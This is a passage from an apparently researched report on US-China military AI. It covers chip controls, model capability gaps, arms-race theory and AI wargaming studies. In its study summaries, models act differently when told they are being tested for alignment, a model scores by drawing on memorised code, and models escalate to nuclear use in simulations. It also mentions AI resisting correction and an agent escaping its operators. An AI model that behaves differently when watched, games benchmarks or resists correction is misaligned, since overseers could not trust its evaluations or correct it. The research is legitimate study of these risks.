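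His point about reliance is reasonable. An army preparing for a possible war with the United States won't want weapons that depend on American spare parts and software updates, and many PLA tenders require Chinese technology. But the PLA can use American chips without relying on them. Its researchers can train software on American chips they already have, then run it on Chinese hardware.

There is strong evidence that PLA units still want these chips. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records for WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies. Requests for restricted Nvidia chips, including some from cyberwarfare units, continued after each round of controls, and 374 companies took part in the trade. Sellers often hid American chips inside servers they described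 as domestic, so a tender that requires Chinese technology may still be filled with Nvidia hardware.

The same records include 540 PLA requests for specific chip models between 2019 and 2025, nearly half of them for the A100 and A800 (The Wire China). The count starts three years before the chip controls, so some of the requests may have been for chips that Nvidia could still freely sell in China. A request also doesn't prove that the PLA received the chips. Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not cut off the PLA's access to chips.

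Huang was therefore wrong if he meant that the PLA wouldn't use American chips. His claim that China already has enough computing power is harder to judge, because no public source shows how much the PLA uses. The PLA's known requests are tiny compared with Chinese production. But PLA units would have little reason to buy American chips through shell companies if Chinese chips suited them equally well. They may want Nvidia's chips mainly for the CUDA software.

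### How far behind Chinese models are

Controls on chips would affect the PLA if they held Chinese models back by years, but the gap is closer to months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best closed model had 368 points.

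Other measurements give longer gaps:

- In cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier, as Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found for Epoch AI in October 2026.
- AISI found a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity for models released up to June 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.
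- The US government's Centre for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall in a test from April 2026 (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

Part of the spread comes from testing different models at different times, and part from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks (standard tests), found a gap of four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so Raschka's three-month figure may somewhat understate the Chinese model's lag.

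A gap of a few months can still mean a big difference in ability. Lyptus found that the length of hacking task a model can handle has been doubling every 5.7 months. At that rate, a model six or seven months behind the leading one would handle tasks less than half as long.

Chip controls can widen the gap only so far, because the PLA could use American open-weight models. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and Raschka puts it 177 days behind the best closed models. The PLA could download it even if every Chinese AI company shut down. Chinese companies also learn from each other. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China commission, that publishing their models helps them stay close to the best American ones despite their shortage of chips.

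### Why a test score is a poor guide to war

Benchmarks usually measure a model running on as much hardware as it needs, but a headquarters with one server has to choose a smaller model. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Both drops are larger than the gap that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates at about four months.

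Some scores also overstate what a model can do in a new situation. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorized in training contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined (Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026)). A model that has memorized the original code can find a planted flaw by spotting the difference, but this wouldn't help it find a real flaw that was already in the original. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so this affects the scores of both countries' models.

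The Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models of the time, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Some of its score may come from memorization, since vulnerabilities that are already public may well be in the training data.

AISI's simulated networks have no defenders to detect and respond to intruders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the attacker. None of the benchmarks used to measure these gaps tests a model on a jammed drone feed or against an enemy trying to deceive it.

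An older model can also be good enough for cyberattacks. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Researchers at the security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. A defender who is slow to install updates is vulnerable even if the attacker's model is six months old.

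### What slows an army down besides chips

The Cipher Brief, an American national security website, says an AI lead of a few months is effectively meaningless militarily because armed forces take years to turn new AI into an advantage. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, told the site that the Pentagon's main obstacle is turning prototypes into systems that soldiers trust. That takes clean data, secure computers, clear authority and connections to old equipment. If he is right, a country that adopts a good model quickly can beat one that adopts a better model more slowly.

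This argument is strong for weapons, which need testing and integration, but weaker for staff software, since the Pentagon added new chatbots to GenAI.mil within months of opening it. It is weakest for cyber operations, because a hacking unit can download a new model and use it the same day, without modifying aircraft or retraining many people. Barry also found that the Chinese model was twice as far behind in cybersecurity as Raschka found the best open-weight model was overall.

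A chip lead is also less useful when military units depend on communications links to draw on it. The Cipher Brief notes that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows access to its models only through the cloud. The American lead in computing power is mostly in data centres, which a forward unit can use only while its links work. The PLA plans to attack those links. A unit that loses them has only the hardware it brought along, and the newest data-centre chips matter least in that situation. The US Army started a project in March 2026 to build AI that works with poor or no connections, but it is still at an early stage.

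CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 articles that PLA officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. These experts worried about military data, communications in a major war, advanced sensors, weak testing and whether they could trust AI systems. The articles show that the PLA had serious problems before the chip controls. They can't show that those problems matter more than chips today, because Washington introduced the main controls only in October 2022.

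Sam Bresnick has also questioned whether the PLA has enough technical talent and whether its centralised decision-making might hinder decision support (CSET).

Chips still matter because computing power can make up for some of these obstacles. An army short of combat data can use chips to generate simulated data, and one short of analysts can have a model read more reports. The PLA lacks recent war experience, so it may need more computing power than the US military to get the same result.

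### What a shortage would delay

| Military use | Likely effect of a chip shortage | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting the best general models | Delay of months | Chinese companies train fewer models and finish them later |
| Combining sensor data across a whole theatre | Longest delay | The PLA needs enough chips for the busiest hour of a battle |
| Language models and agents for staff | Small in trials, larger in daily use | Each extra user adds to the load |
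| Simulated battles | Slower progress | Researchers run fewer at once |
| Single cyberattacks | Almost none | One server is often enough |
| Thousands of long cyber operations at once | Some delay | Longer tasks use many more tokens |
| Target recognition on drones | Almost none | Small models run on ordinary chips |

Sensor fusion is the most exposed to a lack of chips because its results are needed immediately. A staff officer can read a summary ten minutes late, but the position of a moving missile launcher may be useless by then. The PLA would therefore have to own or reserve enough chips for the peak of a battle and leave many of them idle the rest of the time. This is an inference from how the work is done, since no public source shows a lack of chips holding up a PLA fusion system.

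If Beijing gave the PLA priority for scarce chips, civilian companies would bear most of the shortage. But those companies train the models that the PLA uses, so taking their chips would slow the PLA's next generation of software. The delay would reach the PLA later, so outsiders would probably notice it first in Chinese companies' model releases.

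## Arms-race theory, its critics and simulated crises

American officials defend the chip controls partly by saying that the United States must stay ahead of China in a race. If the two countries are racing, each new American system should bring a Chinese response, and vice versa. Since the First World War, theorists have studied when such responses feed each other and when they die down. More recently, researchers have run games in which people or language models play the rivals.

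### Richardson's equations

The best-known model comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and pacifist who also pioneered weather forecasting by calculation. Let x be one country's level of arms, which he measured by spending, and y its rival's. They change over time as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side is the speed at which a country's arms grow or shrink. The terms on the right are:

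- **Reaction (k and l):** how strongly a country responds to its rival's arms. If k is 0.2, the first country adds 20 cents a year for every dollar its rival spends.
- **Fatigue (a and b):** how strongly the cost of a country's own arms holds it back.
- **Grievance (g and h):** resentments and ambitions that would make a country arm even against an unarmed rival.

The build-up levels off if a × b is larger than k × l, and grows without limit if it is smaller. In the table, both countries start at $50 billion, grievance adds $20 billion a year to each, and the second case swaps the values of reaction and fatigue.

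| Year | Reaction 0.2, fatigue 0.4 | Reaction 0.4, fatigue 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| 1 | $60 billion | $80 billion |
| 2 | $68 billion | $116 billion |
| 5 | $84 billion | $273 billion |
| 10 | $95 billion | $829 billion |
| Long run | $100 billion | No limit |

In the first year of the settling case, reaction adds $10 billion to each country's spending, grievance adds $20 billion and fatigue subtracts $20 billion, so spending rises by $10 billion. In the first year of the runaway case, reaction and grievance each add $20 billion and fatigue subtracts $10 billion, so spending rises by $30 billion.

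One country can stop the spiral alone, but it may end up spending far less than its rival. If the first country in the runaway case cut its reaction from 0.4 to 0.05, its spending would eventually settle at $250 billion and its rival's at $600 billion.

Richardson's equations fitted the spending of the two European alliances from 1909 to 1913 very well, but he had only four yearly changes to fit. He thought the equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. The fit for the United States and China is poor so far. China's official budget has grown at a steady rate regardless of American spending, which looks more like a plan tied to economic growth than a strong reaction. The two countries have responded to each other faster with trade restrictions on chips and minerals, but those aren't arms. It is also unclear what x would measure for AI, since an army can copy software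 at almost no cost. The equations still help define the claim that the two countries are in an arms race. It means that reaction outweighs fatigue on both sides, and nobody has measured either for military AI.

### When a rule holds without enforcement

Countries in Richardson's model react mechanically, whereas in game theory they make choices. Suppose the United States and China agree that a person must approve every strike, and each then decides in secret whether to keep the rule or break it to gain speed. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American ranking first.

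| | China keeps the rule | China breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Assurance game:** US keeps the rule | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Assurance game:** US breaks it | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** US keeps the rule | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** US breaks it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The assurance game ranks outcomes in the same order as Rousseau's stag hunt, which Jervis used to explain the security dilemma. If the United States expects China to keep the rule, it gets a payoff of 4 by keeping it too and only 3 by breaking it. China has the same payoffs. Once each trusts the other, neither wants to cheat, and the rule holds without inspectors or penalties.

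If the numbers are amounts as well as ranks, and p is the chance that China keeps the rule, then keeping it is worth 1 + 3p to the United States and breaking it is worth 2 + p. Keeping the rule is better only if p is above one half, so the United States can have some of the doubt that Jervis described and still do better by keeping it.

The prisoner's dilemma swaps the top two outcomes, so each country most wants to be the only one that cheats. If China keeps the rule, the United States gets 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If China breaks it, the United States gets 2 by breaking it and 1 by keeping it. Each country does better by breaking the rule whatever the other does, so both break it and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. A promise doesn't help, because each gains by breaking a promise that the other believes. The rule needs penalties, or a long relationship in which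 a country that cheats loses later cooperation. Even a long relationship works only if each side can see the other cheat, and a software update that removes human approval may be invisible from outside.

Whether the two countries face an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma probably depends on the weapon. Neither government has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war, so a rule against that looks like an assurance game, and Biden and Xi agreed on one in 2024. Drones over the Taiwan Strait look more like a prisoner's dilemma. If radio links are jammed, the side whose drones attack without human approval could have a large advantage in the first hours.

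### Racing to the precipice

Rivals can also hurt themselves by cutting safety to go faster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has these variables:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and **µ**. If µ is large, skill decides the race. If it is small, a team can win by skimping on safety.
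- **s** is the safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **e** is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s, its capability minus its level of safety precautions, wins the race. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0.

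Take the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting an equally careful rival win is worth s × e. The cost is ε/n, because the team would have won one race in n anyway and now runs an extra risk in those races. The gain and the cost balance when se/µ equals 1/n, which gives

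s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if that number is above 1. With µ and e both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity brings it down to 60 percent for five teams and to zero for two.

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk in this model. If µ and e are again 1 and the two teams learn their own capabilities, the risk is 67 percent under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, and it stays the same if they also learn each other's. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader with a close rival has reason to cut corners. Information builds trust in the assurance game because it shows that a rival is keeping a rule, but knowing that the rival is only just behind can do harm.

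Hegseth openly made the model's trade-off in his January memo, when he judged moving too slowly to be more dangerous than imperfect alignment. The percentages don't carry over to military AI, because in the model the first success ends the race and a disaster harms everyone equally. A faulty target-recognition program mostly harms its user's own troops and nearby civilians, while the rival carries on, so an army has more reason to be careful than the teams in the model.

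### The case against calling it a race

Critics of the race framing say AI is a general technology, closer to electricity than to the battleship, and that armies used electricity without anyone speaking of an electricity race. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries have gained most from such technologies by spreading them through the economy, which depends more on training many ordinary engineers than on inventing them first.

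The Moon race ended when Apollo 11 landed. The AI race has no obvious endpoint, and the best Chinese models match the benchmark scores of the best American ones within months. A government that expects to win by some date may take risks for a lead that lasts only until the next model release.

China's policy also gives the critics some support. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025, aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent use by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but sets no date for building a superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) concluded that China does not yet appear bent on racing to build one.

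The loudest calls to race that they quote are American. In 2024 the US-China commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for measures to speed up American innovation and slow rivals. President Trump has written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

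Many people who warn of a threat would benefit if others believed them. AI companies can cite China to argue against regulation, armed forces can cite it to ask for money, and a congressional commission on China has little reason to conclude that China is harmless. But interests can also lead people to understate a threat, as when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, played down the military danger of chips the company wanted to sell.

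### The missile gap

Such claims can go wrong, as they did in the 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American intelligence agencies soon estimated that the Soviet Union could have about 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Analysts based this estimate largely on what Soviet factories could produce, because they had seen hardly any deployed missiles. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out rockets like sausages.

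The US Air Force, which wanted missiles of its own, tended to give higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers than the army and navy. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted it, partly because U-2 spy flights had found no large deployment, but he didn't want to reveal that evidence. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now think about four were operational, while the United States had dozens.

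The missile gap was in America's favour. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union then built a large force and passed the American number around 1970. In Richardson's terms, the Americans had reacted to a y that did not exist, and their build-up raised x, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to arm. Khrushchev's retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also persuaded Soviet leaders that they needed more missiles.

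Most of the open evidence on the PLA is as indirect as those estimates of factory output. Satellite photographs eventually settled the argument about missiles because launchers are large and stay in one place. Photographs can't show how well a target-recognition program works, so a false belief in an "AI gap" could last much longer.

### Replies, and the triple risk

People who believe the race is real can accept much of this criticism. The naval race between Britain and Germany had no finish line either, and Huntington's definition of an arms race doesn't require one. The PLA also gets its software through the spread of AI in the Chinese economy, as its purchases of DeepSeek systems show. People with a stake in the claim that there is a race can still be right. The Pentagon's Replicator programme was openly intended to counter China's advantage in numbers, and a PLA concept targets weak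 points in the way the US fights.

Events after the missile gap support the critics. In 1974 the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the Pentagon's forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union went on to deploy, and found that most of the forecasts had been too low. Intelligence agencies embarrassed by overestimating a rival may then underestimate it.

These replies show a military rivalry in which each side pays attention to the other. They don't show that the build-up in military AI is unusually fast, and they don't show that it would be wise to run faster. Rendall and colleagues address the wisdom of it. They accept that a race may be starting, and give three reasons why trying to reach superintelligence first would be dangerous:

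- **Being overtaken.** At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States.
- **War.** A race would shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and might tempt a weaker state to automate its nuclear launches. Since AI is hard to count, both sides could go to war expecting to win. Fear that a rival would soon be able to destroy one's nuclear forces could also make a government quick to shoot.
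- **Loss of control.** A superintelligent AI might pursue goals that nobody intended and resist correction. Competition makes this more likely by rewarding those who cut safety.

They also give reasons to doubt that an AI race would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over data centres that look harmless. They think a race would most likely add to the danger through Taiwan, which the two countries already dispute and which makes most advanced chips.

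Loss of control matters most for the theory. If a reckless winner could also be a victim, being the only one to cheat is no longer the best outcome, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Shared rules would then be in both countries' interest even if their goals did not change. But this holds only if both governments believe in the danger, and it applies much more to superintelligence than to drones or targeting software, for which the relevant risks are the older ones of war and accident.

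### People in simulated races

Researchers use games to study crises because real ones cannot be rerun. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which people play the United States, China and AI companies. Teams usually split into national blocs, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players made agreements to slow down, but they found it hard to trust each other and often cheated. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation.

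The evidence comes from the memories of three people who ran the games between 2020 and 2024, without counts of how often each thing happened. They designed the game partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, so it is no surprise that races in it go badly.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, used a more controlled design. They had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, respond to a fictional 2026 crisis between an American aircraft carrier group and Chinese maritime militia boats near Taiwan. Each team set rules for a new AI weapon. In the second round, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. In separate runs, three OpenAI models simulated teams playing the same game.

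Telling the human teams that the weapon was more or less accurate had no measurable effect on their choices. The models' choices matched the experts' on about half of the 21 possible actions, but the oldest model, GPT-3.5, matched on 16 and the newer GPT-4o on only nine. The models could be more aggressive than the experts. Whether the simulated players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. All three models are now long out of date.

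### Language models in nuclear crises

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment without human players that set the pattern for later ones, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, eight invented nations, all run by the same model, chose among 27 actions on each of 14 simulated days. All five models tested escalated to some degree, usually by building up arms, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. Some of this escalation occurred in a scenario that began with no conflict.

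In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could announce one thing and do another. At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but in two of them a rule that simulated accidents had pushed a lesser choice to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. When one side took a nuclear step, its opponent backed off only a quarter of the time.

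GPT-5.2 lost every game without a time limit but won 75 percent of those with one, because it escalated when it was about to lose. A model that looks restrained in one test may not be in another. But the scenarios also encouraged the use of force. Some included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again, and the briefings gave the players personalities, one of them risk-seeking.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use. The researchers, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and tested eight models on thousands of variations, five times each, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time and nuclear threats 8 to 22 percent of the time, depending on the model.

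Part of the difference arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. In an average game in Payne's tournament, the two players together made about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of the games would contain at least one. The rest of the difference probably comes from facing an opponent that retaliates, and from the deadlines.

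Models in the benchmark often answered the same question differently from one run to the next. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did this on 42 percent, more than any other model. That matters because PLA units have been requesting DeepSeek systems, although few of the known requests concern decisions to attack. Models also chose nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10 percent when they advised the United States, a difference that may partly reflect the countries' real doctrines. Whether a model was Chinese explains little about how often it chose nuclear options, since the Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek made nuclear threats most often and ERNIE, from China's Baidu, chose nuclear options least often.

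### What models do in the simple games

A language model can also play the two-by-two game directly. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two models repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. Attacking a peaceful opponent gave a player its best outcome, so this was a prisoner's dilemma. Four models played 80 games under each set of rules.

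| Rules | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players, known to last ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% |

Theory predicts the result for games of known length. In the last round neither side has future rewards to protect, so both attack. That removes the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the first. The effect of messages is more interesting for diplomacy, because they cut the share of wars by about a third even though they were not binding and changed none of the rewards. But in the two-player games of unknown length, nearly all the wars began in the first round, so the models mostly attacked before the other side had shown whether it could be trusted, whereas real governments usually have a history with each other.

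### From a game to a command post

Chupilkin warns that the results of this game don't directly describe how states behave, and the same holds for the other games. Three studies show how much a model's choices can depend on the setting.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with American graduate students in four crisis exercises, one of them on the United States, China and Taiwan. A model picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 percent in the second. With three to six options per question, random picking would match 17 to 33 percent of the time, so by the second round the models matched the students about as often as chance would. The comparison can't rule out that another group of students would also have chosen differently.

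The language of the prompt may also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a country with nuclear weapons against one without. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Jensen and colleagues' own benchmark is entirely in English, so it is a weak guide to how models would advise a Chinese headquarters working in Chinese.

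In the third study, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and China's Kimi K3, how willing they were to start a war, from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When he added one sentence telling the models that somebody was testing their alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model's score dropped. The chance of success had less effect on their answers, and civilian casualties became the most important factor for 12 models instead of three. An army that tests a model before buying it could therefore get much more peaceful answers than its officers would get later.

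In real command, a model advises people. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of American commanders in Europe who give a model reports of Russian troop movements and ask it for ways to deter an attack. The model would have instructions, documents and tools that the tested versions lack, and officers could reject its advice. They could also follow it too readily, and none of the games with language models measures whether they would. An experiment that gave some teams of officers a model and others none would better show how its advice affects their decisions than another tournament between models.

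It would also have to test for errors in the briefing itself, as when the chatbot misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo. In the games, the designers write the briefing and the models only choose how to respond.

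## Agreements and rules on human control of military AI

Since 2024 the United States and China have repeatedly declared that people should stay in control of military AI, but they have signed no treaty on this. Most of what they agreed is recorded only in the summaries each government publishes after a meeting. The best evidence of how seriously to take the agreements is the wording of those summaries and what happened in the following months.

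### Four meetings

| Meeting | Commitment on AI | Form | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | None, only an exchange of views on risks | No joint text | No second round under President Biden |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Similar sentences in two separate summaries | No public talks on the details |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, plus a military memorandum on crises | Two separate summaries | Memorandum unfinished in early December |
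| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | The two governments' accounts differ | An interview and a state news report | No written text |

None of these commitments is legally binding. Either government could drop them without breaking a law.

The Geneva talks were the first on AI between the two governments. Afterwards, American officials said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions.

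The Lima sentence is the most specific commitment so far. In the White House's wording, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers the decision but not the information behind it, so a president with ten minutes to respond to a false alarm from an AI warning system would still be complying. The promise also required little change from Washington, because the Pentagon had adopted a similar policy in its 2022 nuclear review. It still took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but no talks had followed by early May 2026.

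The Trump administration's talks with China addressed a different concern. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the two sides discussed how to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, as Lawder reported for Reuters. China's foreign ministry confirmed the planned dialogue a few days later, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai published an analysis that called the dialogue's long-term outlook promising, while contributors to the Stanford DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would achieve.

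Trade negotiators have so far handled the AI talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, devotes one sentence to AI, at the end of an account of economic talks in New York on 20 September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese. This arrangement suits talks on chips or commercial models, but it is an odd way to set rules for weapons.

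Days later in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on the three items in the table. China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts the next exchange on AI "in November 2026" and promises the military memorandum "as soon as possible". The White House wrote that the exchange would occur "by" November and that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (SI), according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's list doesn't mention this agreement and uses "AI" throughout, though the name matters little.

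Neither text defines an AI incident or names the office that would answer a call. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a way for the two countries to alert each other to "serious incidents" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)), which also leaves the term undefined. A hacking agent that escapes its operators and attacks a foreign hospital would presumably count. A collision between two drones might count too, or it might belong to the military channel.

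The military track has moved more steadily. Defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November, and naval officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. But the memorandum is unfinished, partly because US administration officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Nothing published about the memorandum mentions AI.

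### Shenzhen, according to Bessent and according to Xinhua

On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted the agreement among the main achievements of the trip.

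Xinhua's account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is much weaker. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". In this version, Xi urges a goal but doesn't report an agreement or mention the military. He had used almost the same words in Washington in September, when speaking about AI in general.

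Nothing in writing settles the difference. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement, and on 20 November the United States had not published any account of the meeting (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued the same day has a paragraph on nuclear risk where the Lima sentence would have fitted, but the declaration does not mention AI (Xinhua's *Full text*, 2026). It repeats that nuclear war must never be fought and promises a dialogue. Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

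Bessent probably didn't invent the exchange, since China has accepted the same principle for nuclear weapons and the PLA's newspaper has insisted for years that commanders make the decisions. Xinhua may have left out the military part because Beijing prefers general language, or because Xi agreed with a remark by Trump without regarding it as a commitment, but outsiders can't tell which.

Even on Bessent's account the rule is unclear, because he gave two versions of it. The first, that a human must be involved in "any military decisions", might forbid a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself, unless switching it on counts as involvement. The second, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", would allow the gun, as well as a swarm of a thousand drones that choose their own targets after a general has ordered the attack. This weaker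 version forbids almost nothing that either military is known to want. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

### The wider forums

Larger groups of countries have produced longer texts, but these aren't binding either. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), the United States promoted its own Political Declaration, and the UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons.

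| Text | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM *Call to Action*, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 countries by late 2024 | Author | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 for, 4 against | For | Abstained |
| REAIM *Blueprint for Action*, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 countries | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
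| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, November 2025 | 156 for, 5 against | Against | Abstained |
| REAIM *Pathways to Action*, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries present | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Hague text was short and vague, and both countries signed it. As the texts became more detailed, China stayed out, and the United States left as well after the change of administration in 2025. China declined to endorse the Seoul document, which called for human control over nuclear decisions, but two months later Xi accepted nearly the same idea in Lima. So China's objection in Seoul was probably to the forum or to something else in the document.

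Under the Political Declaration, governments should test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off systems that misbehave. The first American draft, of February 2023, also included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the version that other governments joined that November did not.

The most recent step came on 21 November 2026, two days after Shenzhen, when governments meeting in Geneva under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that the governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted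 binding rules. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any member can block the result. Still, this is the only process on this list that has a drafting deadline and includes the United States, China and Russia.

### Which weapons each government would restrict

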